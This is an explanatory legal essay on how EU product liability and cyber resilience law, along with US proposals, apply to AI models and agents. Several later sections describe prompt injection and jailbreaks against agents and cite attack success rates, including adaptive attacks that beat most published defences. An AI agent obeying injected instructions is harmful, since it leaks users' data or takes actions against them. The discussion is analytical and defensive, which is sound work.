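# Software product liability and cyber resilience law applied to AI models and agents

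## How software makers avoided liability and what the new laws change

Product liability law lets a person harmed by a defective product claim money from the company that made it. Cyber resilience law is newer and applies before harm occurs, requiring manufacturers to build and maintain connected products so that they are hard for attackers to break into. For decades, neither applied much to software. Car makers and drug companies paid for defects in their products, but software makers usually paid nothing when a program crashed, lost data or let an intruder in. Two European Union laws adopted in 2024, the Cyber Resilience Act and a revised Product Liability Directive, change this. They take effect as companies increasingly build software on AI models, whose behaviour no one fully specifies in advance.

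### Duties before the sale, money after the harm

Safety regulation sets duties that a manufacturer must meet before it may sell a product. Public authorities enforce these duties, typically with inspections, recalls and fines, and can act on a breach even if nobody is hurt. Liability law applies only when someone suffers harm and sues. A court then decides whether the manufacturer must pay the victim.

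Under safety regulation, the manufacturer of a smart door lock must ensure before selling it that it meets security requirements. Under liability law, someone who is burned because the lock jammed during a fire can claim for the injury, whatever certificates the lock carried. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) excuses a manufacturer on grounds of compliance only where complying with the law made the product defective.

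### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it did less than a careful company would have done, and that this failure caused the harm. In software cases, the claimant has to reconstruct what the developers knew and how they tested, mostly from documents the developers hold.

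Under strict liability, the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, and the manufacturer pays however careful its engineers were. American courts adopted strict liability for products in the 1960s, after the California Supreme Court's decision in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a home woodworking machine. The European Community followed with a directive in 1985. The European Parliament and Council still defend liability without fault as the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technological production.

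American law sorts defects into three kinds, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, defined in its Restatement (Third) of Torts in 1998. A manufacturing defect means that an item departs from its intended design, like a bottle with a hairline crack. A design defect means that the design itself is at fault, because a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A warning defect means that instructions or warnings were missing or inadequate, and better ones would have reduced such a risk. Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. The other two kinds depend on what was reasonable, which brings them close to negligence. European law instead applies a single test, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

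Every copy of a program has the same bugs, so most software disputes are about design or warnings rather than individual faulty copies. The distinction is slightly less clear for AI models, because a model can answer the same question safely a thousand times and dangerously once. A lawyer could present the dangerous answer either as a single faulty item or as the result of a design flaw. The choice would matter in an American court, because a claimant who proves that an item was faulty does not have to show that a better design existed.

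### Why software makers seldom paid

One obstacle to holding software makers liable was doubt about whether software is a product. The 1985 directive applied to movable goods and electricity. A program on a disc seemed to fit that definition much better than the same program downloaded or run as a service on someone else's computer. The law firm Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* mentions "some debate" on the point, and the European Parliament and Council gave uncertainty over the word "product" as a reason for revising the directive. American courts have also debated the question, often using tangibility as the test. If software was not a product, claimants could not use strict liability and had to rely on negligence or contract.

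A second obstacle applies even to things that are plainly products. Product liability law compensates for injury and property damage, but not for purely financial loss. American lawyers call this the economic loss rule. Its best-known statement is the US Supreme Court's decision in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), where turbines on supertankers had broken down and damaged only themselves. Applying maritime law, the Court held that the companies chartering the ships had no product liability claim and that any remedy had to come from their contracts. State courts apply their own versions of the rule.

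The rule strongly favours software makers because software failures mostly cause financial loss, such as when a payroll run goes wrong or a shop cannot take orders for a day. Under the new Directive, pure economic loss still does not by itself trigger liability, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy. People can claim money lost as a result of a covered harm, such as wages missed after an injury. If a defective AI agent deletes a family's photographs and no backup exists, the family can claim the cost of recovering them, but it has no claim under the Directive if the agent books the wrong flight.

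The economic loss rule sent claimants to contract law, where the software maker's own licence had already excluded most of the claim. A typical licence supplies the program "as is", excludes the warranties of quality that sales law would otherwise imply, and caps damages at a small sum, often the price of the software. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, expressly allows a seller to exclude implied warranties. Courts do not uphold every such term, but a customer with a modest loss would rarely pay a lawyer to challenge one.

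The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that injured people also struggle to gather evidence against manufacturers, and that growing technical complexity makes this harder.

### Why AI models and agents fit badly

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines a foundation model as a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Law written for physical goods judges a product against its intended and foreseeable uses. Unlike a ladder, which has only a few such uses, a foundation model has an open-ended number, and its developer may never learn what the companies building on it plan to use it for.

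Many foundation models are hosted models, which run on the provider's servers. Customers use them over the internet and never receive a copy. The older law also focused on the moment a product left its maker, but a hosted model never leaves, and the provider can change it for every customer at once. The Directive counts software as a product even when a company supplies it as an online service, and keeps manufacturers liable for as long as they control it.

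Developers lose much of their control over an open-weight model once they release it, because anyone can download its trained parameters (its weights), run them and retrain them. The developer cannot recall a copy or push a repair to it, and someone else may have removed the safeguards before the harm occurred. Developers also often give the weights away, while product law mainly covers commercial supply.

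An agent is software that uses a foundation model to take actions with tools, such as running code or making purchases. Nannini and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act does not legally define agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the added danger by comparing an agent with a chatbot. People can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent working in a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. The agent may also repeat the error before anyone notices.

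Agents read web pages and emails, which exposes them to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in this material so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. Syed and colleagues review a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attackers succeeded in about a quarter of attempts against an agent built on GPT-4, a 2023 model. Rates for current models may be quite different, but the difficulty of assigning liability does not depend on the rate. Courts are used to tracing an injury to a part and the part to its maker, but when an agent empties an account, those who might be responsible include the model's developer, the company that built the agent, the supplier of a tool it used and the stranger who wrote the web page.

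### The Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a safety regulation that identifies two problems: widespread vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can exploit) with inconsistent security updates to fix them, and buyers who lack the information to choose secure products. The Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", its term for the connected hardware and software it covers, and requires manufacturers to keep dealing with vulnerabilities after the sale. It does not set up a compensation scheme for victims. It covers a hosted model only in some cases, chiefly when the model is the remote part of a manufacturer's own product. The Act takes effect in stages, the last on 11 December 2027 (EU Monitor, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2024).

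The revised Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 directive. It keeps strict liability and settles the question of whether software is a product by explicitly including it, AI systems among them. It also lets people claim for the loss of private data, eases the claimant's burden of proof, and prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability to injured people by contract. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for putting it into national law.

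Many governments were late in writing the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. The delay matters to victims because, under EU Court of Justice case law, they cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, which may help victims slightly.

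The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). The 1985 rules continue to apply to older products (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The cutoff is unclear for a model that its provider keeps updating. The law treats a product that has undergone a "substantial modification" as new, so a large enough retraining could arguably bring a model from 2025 under the new rules, while a routine update presumably would not.

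### Proposals in the United States

In the United States the changes are still proposals. The White House's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for legislation that would make software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions, and would stop companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. It also called for a safe harbour, a rule that would shield companies from liability if they met a stated standard. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced three months earlier, would instead protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they publish specified information about their models.

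### The law that Europe dropped

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion to the Directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, such as negligence. The European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, *AI liability directive*, describes its two main tools. Under a rebuttable presumption of causality, courts would have accepted the link between the fault and the harm unless the defendant disproved it. They could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage.

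Parliament was divided over the proposal. A study for its legal affairs committee in September 2024 recommended widening it to cover general-purpose AI and software generally, but in May 2025 the internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission had already announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the text, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that this came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and says American opposition may have played a part. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove a connection. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and the formal notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), followed on 6 October.

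This is worst for people whose harm the revised Directive does not cover, such as job applicants rejected by a biased screening system. They can still sue if national law recognises their claim, but they will not get the help with proof that the proposal offered.

### The AI Act and the timetable

The AI Act of 2024 is also safety regulation. It bans a few uses of AI, places duties on "high-risk" uses such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The postponement took effect on 27 July. It was made because the technical standards that set out how to comply were not ready and national authorities were not in place. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according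 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard.

| Date | Law | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2024 | Product Liability Directive | Enters into force |
| 10 December 2024 | Cyber Resilience Act | Enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Rules on the bodies that assess products apply |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers' reporting duties apply |
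| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | National laws due; new rules cover products marketed from this day |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Remaining duties apply |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply |

The order of these dates puts claimants at a disadvantage. Under the Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. Most of the security requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act and all the high-risk duties in the AI Act will not yet apply during the first year of the new liability rules, so they cannot trigger the presumption. A person harmed by an AI product in 2027 will usually need another way to prove the defect.

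## When an AI model falls under the Cyber Resilience Act

Whether an AI model falls under the Cyber Resilience Act depends mostly on how it reaches the user. If a company offers the same model on a website and in a phone app, the Act normally doesn't cover the website, but it does cover the app, including the model. Manufacturers of covered products have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in them since September 2026.

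The Act defines a product with digital elements as hardware or software together with any "remote data processing solutions" that belong to it. Components that companies market separately also count. Businesses found the limits of this definition unclear, so the European Commission adopted guidance on them on 27 July 2026, C(2026) 5252. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. National authorities will probably follow the guidance anyway, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act.

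### What makes software a product

To fall under the Act, a product must first be hardware or software. An app or an agent's program is clearly software, but a file of model weights alone may not be.

For the Act to apply, a company must also supply the product on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The company can be based anywhere, and the product can be free. The European Parliament and Council list several signs of commercial activity besides charging a price, such as using the software to sell other services, or requiring users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free chatbot app that sells subscriptions would meet this test, and one that requires users to provide their conversations as training data probably would too.

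The Act does not cover software that a company builds only for its own use. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives the example of an insurer's own claims-management application. An agent that an insurer builds to process claims would also fall outside the Act, even if it handles thousands of customers' files. The Act also lets companies release unfinished test versions that do not comply, but only for as long as they need to test them and gather feedback. AI companies often launch agents as "previews", but a company that sells a preview for a year would struggle to justify it as a test version.

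The Cyber Resilience Act requires that a product's intended or reasonably foreseeable use include a data connection to a device or network. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that, under the adopted guidance, one side must deliberately encode information and the other must be able to decode it, which excludes a simple on-off signal. Any app that sends prompts to a server meets this requirement. A model running offline on a laptop probably does too, though less clearly, because people who download a model will foreseeably connect it to other software. The connection can be indirect, and the European Parliament and Council count files and links between programs as ways of connecting.

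For AI, the most important condition is where the software runs. According to the summary of the adopted guidance in Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the user must obtain the software and operate it on their own side. Installed phone apps and browser extensions meet this condition, but web applications reached only through a browser do not. Nor do progressive web apps, which are websites that behave much like installed apps. In the Commission's wording, which the law firm Lewis Silkin quotes, a program that runs elsewhere and is "merely accessed by the user" does not become a product "on that basis alone". The Commission also excludes ordinary websites, even though they run some code on the visitor's device, unless they support the functions of a product.

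The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), was less clear than the adopted guidance. The draft treated offering software for "download or remote access" as creating a new copy for each user. On that reading, a chatbot on a website could have counted as a product that its developer had placed on the market. The adopted guidance rules out this reading, which is probably its most important change for AI companies.

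The distinction between opening a chatbot in a browser and opening it in an app is slightly arbitrary from a security point of view. A chatbot that reads a user's email is open to prompt injection either way, and the damage could be the same.

### When the servers count as part of the product

Many apps do very little without their servers, so the Act treats some remote software as part of the product. To count as a remote data processing solution, the software must process data at a distance, which Orrick says typically means outside the user's own environment, with cloud computing as the usual example. The product must also be unable to perform one of its functions without that processing, and the manufacturer must have designed and developed the software or had someone do so under its responsibility.

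On the first question, the European Commission said in the March draft that any function counts, including minor ones such as synchronising files or logging a user in. Analysing usage data purely for statistics does not count, because the product works without it. A chatbot app clearly depends on its model, because it cannot answer anything without it.

The servers used to train the model are probably outside the Act, while those that run the finished model for the app's users are inside. The draft guidance had listed receiving updates among a product's functions, but the adopted version leaves out the systems that distribute security updates, along with other internal systems such as personnel databases and the automated pipelines that developers use to build and test software. A training cluster resembles those pipelines, and an app keeps working when training stops.

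On the second question, the draft distinguishes software made to order from software that anyone can license. A manufacturer is responsible for remote software if a supplier builds it solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications, and the manufacturer owns the result, regardless of who operates the servers. A developer that runs its own model on rented cloud computers has designed the model, so the model is part of its product, but the rented hardware is not.

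A company that adds a ready-made online service to its product has not designed that service. The draft treats the service much like a component from another supplier, whose risks the manufacturer must assess and limit. The consultancy Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes the same division in the adopted guidance.

The draft uses the example of a bank's phone app. The app connects to an interface on the bank's servers. This interface is part of the product because the bank designed it and customers could not make payments without it. The app also contains a customer support chat that another company developed and runs. The chat counts as a component because it performs one of the app's functions but the bank did not design it. The draft excludes the bank's ledger, which sits behind the interface, from the product because the ledger does not interact directly with the app or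 support one of its functions.

The draft applies the Act to the parts of a system that process data for the product's functions, and a chatbot's model processes every prompt. An AI developer might argue that its model is like the ledger because both sit behind an interface, but that argument looks weak. Another of the draft's examples, a remote service for an industrial robot, is much closer to an AI model and passes both tests. The robot's manufacturer designed the service, which uses images from the robot's camera to locate a part and sends back commands to pick it up.

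### Five ways to supply a model

The same hosted model can therefore have three different positions under the Act. The table adds two cases in which more of the software runs on the user's machine. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another.

| How the user gets the model | What runs on the user's side | Position of the model | Who has the manufacturer's duties |
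|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in a browser | A website | Outside the Act | Nobody |
| Developer's own phone app | The app | Part of the product, as a remote data processing solution | The model's developer |
| Another company's app that calls the model over an API | The app | Third-party component | The app's maker |
| Downloaded coding agent | The agent's program | Part of the product if the agent's maker also developed the model, otherwise a component | The agent's maker |
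| Open-weight model run locally | The weights and a program to run them | Unsettled | The developer, if the release is software and commercial |

The third case is very common. The app's maker often runs its own server between the app and the model, which adds instructions to each prompt and checks what the user may do. That server is part of the product, while the model behind it is a component. Paying the model's developer to adjust the model slightly would probably not change this, because under the draft a slightly modified version of a standard service still belongs to its supplier.

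This arrangement places the legal duties on the app's maker, which knows less about the model than its supplier does and cannot inspect a hosted model's weights or retrain it. In the draft, the European Commission suggests that manufacturers write security guarantees into their contracts, ask suppliers to tell them about changes, and rely on evidence such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. That certificate covers how an organisation manages information security, so it is little evidence of whether a model will follow instructions hidden in an email. The draft gives the bank more useful practical advice, which is to keep the chat away from the core banking functions, control what data passes between them, and check the content. The same precautions would limit the harm from prompt injection even if the model remained vulnerable to it.

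Who designed the model also affects how the law treats a change to it. Under the draft, a major change to another company's cloud service is not a substantial modification of the product that relies on it. If a model's developer replaces the model behind its API, other companies' apps that call it do not become new products, although their makers may have to revise their risk assessments. The same replacement behind the developer's own app could be a substantial modification if it introduced new security risks.

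A downloaded coding agent runs in the user's editor or terminal, reads files and executes commands, and usually sends its requests to a hosted model. If the agent lets the user choose between models, its maker's own model is part of the product and the others are components. Before the Commission's draft guidance appeared, the law firm DLA Piper suggested in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that cloud features might fall outside the Act if they were optional and the program was complete without them. The draft is stricter because it counts every function the product offers. If a code editor's maker had developed the model behind the editor's optional AI assistant, that model would therefore be part of the product.

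Some makers publish the agent's program free as open-source software and charge only for the model. In one of the draft's examples, a free command-line tool is not on the market merely because its publisher also sells optional training and consultancy. In another, a free VPN app, which routes a user's internet traffic through other servers, is on the market if users can pay through it for extra servers. A free coding agent that connects users to its maker's paid model looks much more like the VPN app.

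The Act can also apply because of the code that coding agents write. Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws that apply when an agent's code goes into products with digital elements. The company that sells such a product is its manufacturer, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

### Whether weights are computer code

Under the Act, software must consist of "computer code". In the March draft, the European Commission explained that code generally means machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. A model's weights do not fit either description well, because they are numbers, often billions of them, that a separate program loads and combines with the user's input.

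Other EU texts give this narrow reading some support. The Act's recitals refer to openly shared "software and data", which suggests that the two are different things. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written for the AI Act, list code, instructions, programs, operating systems and applications as the software components of an AI system. The list does not include weights, though the guidelines were not addressing this question.

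One argument for counting weights as code is that they largely determine how hardware processes data in an AI model, which is the role the same guidelines give to software components. Excluding weights would also exempt the part of the model that determines whether it follows a malicious instruction. The Court of Justice often interprets laws in the light of their purpose, and the European Parliament and Council wanted manufacturers to secure products "in their entirety". The narrow reading fits the wording better but is hard to reconcile with that aim.

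Whether model weights count as software makes little difference for most commercial AI products. A company that sells an app with a model inside it has to secure the whole app, even if the law regards the weights as data. The question matters more when a developer publishes the weights alone. If weights are not software, the developer has not supplied a product. Companies that build on the weights might also avoid the Act's specific duty to check components, because the definition of a component, reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, refers only to software or hardware. They would still have to assess the risks the weights create for their own products.

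Developers usually publish some code with the weights, such as a program for loading and running the model. That code is software, but it is unclear whether it makes the whole release a software product or whether the weights remain separate data.

### Whether an open-weight release is open source

If a release counts as software, its developer may still avoid most of the Act by showing that it is free and open-source software that the developer does not monetise. The Act defines free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Openly Shared*, the phrase "openly shared" was added deliberately, and it makes the Act's definition stricter than the organisation's own. Under the adopted guidance, the code must be available to the public, so software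 whose code is given only to paying customers does not qualify, even if it has an open-source licence.

The first difficulty is that nobody has established what a model's source code is. Developers produce weights by running training code on a large collection of data, much as programmers produce machine code by compiling source code. If this comparison is right, the source is the training code and perhaps the data, and most open-weight developers do not publish both. In the draft, the European Commission justified the requirement by saying that people cannot practically modify software without its source code. That reason applies only weakly to weights, because people can modify a model without the training code or data by training the published weights further on their own examples.

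The AI Act addresses open-source models more directly than the Cyber Resilience Act, which does not mention parameters. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, explains that open source under the AI Act means access to a model's code, parameters and architecture under a free and open licence, but does not guarantee access to the training data. A release could therefore be open source under the AI Act while its status under the Cyber Resilience Act remained doubtful.

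Licences are a simpler obstacle. Some open-weight models come with standard open-source licences, which grant all the necessary rights. Others come with the developer's own terms, which may forbid certain uses. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Such terms are hard to reconcile with a definition that requires software to be freely usable, even though very few companies would reach the limit.

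A developer whose model does not meet the Act's definition of open-source software may have heavier duties. The Act can apply to products that a company supplies free of charge in a business context, and the developer could not rely on the rule that open-source software is not on the market unless its maker monetises it. A large company that gave away a model under a restrictive licence could then have all of a manufacturer's duties, while a rival that used a standard open-source licence had few or none.

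Many developers publish a model's weights and also sell access to a hosted copy. The adopted guidance treats a free "community version" separately from a nearly identical paid one, so selling the hosted copy should not by itself bring the free weights onto the market. That would change if the free release steered users towards paid services, as the VPN app does. Open-source software from non-profit developers does not count as being on the market even if it earns money, provided they spend everything left after costs on their non-profit aims.

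### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

A company or foundation that publishes open-source software without placing it on the market may still be an open-source software steward. The Act uses this term for an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and helps keep it viable. Individuals cannot be stewards. An organisation can be both the steward of the free version of its software and the manufacturer of the paid version.

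Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with market surveillance authorities. According to CMS, their other duties depend on the support they give. A steward that provides the infrastructure for developing the software must report severe security incidents, and one that contributes engineers must also report vulnerabilities it knows attackers are exploiting. Stewards are exempt from the assessment that manufacturers must complete before a sale, and they may not put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on the software.

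A developer that keeps releasing improved versions of an open-weight model, fixes the code that runs it and encourages companies to build on it looks like a steward, if the release counts as open source at all. A developer that publishes the weights once and does no further work on them probably isn't one, because it gives no sustained support. So the less a developer does for its model after release, the fewer duties it is likely to have. The line between these two cases is also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that the Commission did not exempt organisations that give only incidental support.

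A company that builds an open-source model into its own product must check the model with due care, whatever the publisher's status. Orrick notes that the company does not become responsible for making the component itself comply with the Act, but its finished product must comply in full.

### The rules for hosted models outside the Act

A model that people use only through a browser still falls under other EU rules. NIS 2, a directive on the cybersecurity of organisations in important sectors, applies to cloud computing services, including software that a provider runs online for its customers. It generally covers medium-sized and larger providers, roughly those with at least 50 staff, so a large company offering a hosted model would probably be covered. NIS 2 regulates how an organisation manages its security risks, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act sets requirements for each product.

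A developer that offers a cloud service and an app may have to follow both laws for the same servers. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to resolve this overlap and says the adopted guidance does not.

The AI Act applies to models directly, however people reach them. DLA Piper reports that duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and others that the Commission designates. Their providers must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that this includes protecting the weights from theft, since a thief could run the model without its safeguards. The paper argues that the Act's duties for companies further down the supply chain reflect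 traditional product and security risks, and fit poorly with the ways people can misuse or exploit agents.

An agent that runs entirely on its provider's servers could therefore be subject to strict rules against model theft but not to any product-specific requirement to resist prompt injection. If the agent is a high-risk system, the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements will apply to it, but not before December 2027. Someone injured by such an agent may still have a claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which has a wider scope than the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission has said it may issue further guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act interact.

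## What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of an AI product

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess the security risks of their products, reduce them before the sale and keep dealing with vulnerabilities afterwards. It does not require software to be free of flaws. For example, a company that sells an email assistant (an agent that runs as a phone app, reads the user's messages and sends replies) already has to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Most of its duties start on 11 December 2027.

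### From risk assessment to CE mark

The company begins with a written risk assessment, which covers how people will use the assistant, what it can reach and who might attack it. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security firm's account of the Commission's July guidance, explains that the manufacturer must judge any remaining risk against the level of security appropriate for the product. Cost, commercial strategy and the company's appetite for risk do not by themselves justify leaving a risk in place. The Commission has approved the content of this guidance but, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, will formally adopt it only when all the language versions are ready.

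The risk assessment determines how the company applies Annex I, the Act's list of security requirements. Part I of the annex requires the product, among other things, to have secure default settings, give attackers as few ways in as possible, limit the damage when an attack succeeds, and record security-relevant activity. The product must also protect data and commands from manipulation that the user has not authorised, which is close to a description of prompt injection. Under these requirements, the email assistant might need to ask the user before writing to a new address and to log every action.

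Part II requires the manufacturer to identify and document vulnerabilities, fix them without delay, test the product regularly, and distribute security updates. Orrick says that repeating the same tests at intervals is not enough, because the manufacturer must also check whether new threats call for new tests. This matters for AI models because a model trained to resist a fixed set of test attacks may still fail against others.

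The company must check the components it builds in and tell their maintainers about any vulnerabilities it finds. It also needs a software bill of materials, a formal record of the product's components. Slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany (HPI, 2026) describe two formats for such records, CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0, that can include an AI model and details of its training. The Act doesn't clearly require the record to include these, since model weights may not count as components. If the model is hosted, the supplier can also replace it and leave the record out of date.

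Most manufacturers can assess their own products. They compile technical documents, sign a declaration that the product complies, and apply the CE mark. Stricter rules apply to "important" products, which include web browsers and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes. Classification depends on a product's core functionality, so a browser with a built-in agent would count as important but the email assistant would not, even if an attacker could do as much damage through either.

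Makers of browsers and smart home assistants can assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards or an equivalent that the Act recognises. Otherwise they need an outside assessor. No such standard was available for any product category on 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The two core standards, on secure development and vulnerability handling, were due by 31 October.

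A manufacturer that breaches Annex I or its main duties under the Act faces a fine of up to €15 million, or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €600 million. Authorities can also order a product off the market.

### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

The Act's definitions, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, describe a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Prompt injection exploits a model's inability to reliably tell its user's instructions from other text it reads. This weakness appears to meet the definition, since "susceptibility" is broad enough to include behaviour that no programmer wrote. A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions, and an attacker can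 reach an email assistant by sending its user an email.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists prompt injection among the AI-specific risks that companies must assess and mitigate "in line with relevant provisions of the AI Act". A manufacturer could argue that the Commission leaves prompt injection to that law. The argument is weak, because the AI Act's cybersecurity duties cover only high-risk systems and models with systemic risk, so many ordinary agents would have no rule on prompt injection. A policy paper also cannot narrow a definition in legislation. A recital of the Cyber Resilience Act itself says makers of high-risk AI products should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessments.

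Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, are harder to classify. If a jailbreak makes a customer service agent reveal another customer's records, the product has failed to protect data, and the weakness is a vulnerability. If the model only writes insults or explains how to make a weapon, nobody has interfered with the product's data or functions. The requirements in Annex I mainly concern the security of data and functions, and a regulator would probably treat dangerous text as a matter for the AI Act. A literal reading could still cover such text, because EU law defines a cyber threat widely enough to include harm to people other than users.

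A harmful answer with no attacker involved, such as a wrong drug dose, is not an exploitable vulnerability, because exploitation needs an adversary. Accidents that destroy data may still count as security incidents. The Act takes its definition of an incident from the NIS 2 directive, which covers events that compromise data or services, whether or not someone attacked them. If the email assistant misunderstands a request and deletes the user's mailbox, the company may have had an incident, which it would have to report if it was severe. However, authorities may decide that the Act's security purpose excludes ordinary mistakes.

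### A weakness with no complete fix

Annex I requires manufacturers to supply products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this could ban every agent that reads emails or web pages from strangers, because prompt injection is a known vulnerability that nobody has eliminated.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports that, in 123 test cases, attacks on an agent that operates a web browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's safeguards and 11.2% with them. Three months later, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards, and said that this still left a meaningful risk. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker may be able to send a million emails.

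Developers' own tests may also understate the problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, with attacks adapted to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although developers had originally reported near-zero attack success rates for the majority. Newer models may resist better, but a low rate in a manufacturer's tests is weak evidence of security unless the testers tried to get around the specific safeguards in use.

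The Act gives manufacturers some flexibility. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's copy of the annex, the requirement applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". Sorena, summarizing the Commission's answers to common questions, adds that manufacturers judge exploitability case by case and can take existing controls into account. The maker of the email assistant could argue that hidden instructions may mislead the model but cannot do much harm, because the app sends nothing until the user approves it. That argument would depend on how carefully users read what they approve.

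The guidance also lets manufacturers delay some fixes. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) gives two examples. A manufacturer could wait for a slightly later release that would also fix other vulnerabilities, or delay a fix that would needlessly take a critical system offline if applied immediately. Neither example helps much with prompt injection, since a short delay makes sense only if a fix is coming.

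Under the guidance, as Orrick summarises it, a manufacturer may have to change a product's design, functions or intended purpose if the available measures cannot adequately address a risk. For example, the manufacturer of an email assistant might have to remove its ability to send messages automatically, or stop it from acting on requests from unknown senders. A warning in the user instructions would not be an adequate substitute.

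Under this reading, companies can sell agents but must justify each power they give an agent. Regulators are left with the difficult question of what success rate for attacks is acceptable, because the Act doesn't set one. A rate that is tolerable for an agent that suggests restaurants could be far too high for one that can transfer money.

### Reporting within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the European Commission, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available for a vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident.

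The report goes to the national incident response team through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Schutzwerk notes that the reporting duty covers products already on the market and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

The 24-hour reporting period begins when an initial assessment establishes the facts with reasonable certainty. A published method of attack triggers it only if someone has used the method, and a flaw in a component triggers it only if attackers are exploiting the flaw in the manufacturer's own product. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the reporting platform does not record when a manufacturer learned of an exploited vulnerability, so manufacturers need their own records to show that they reported in time.

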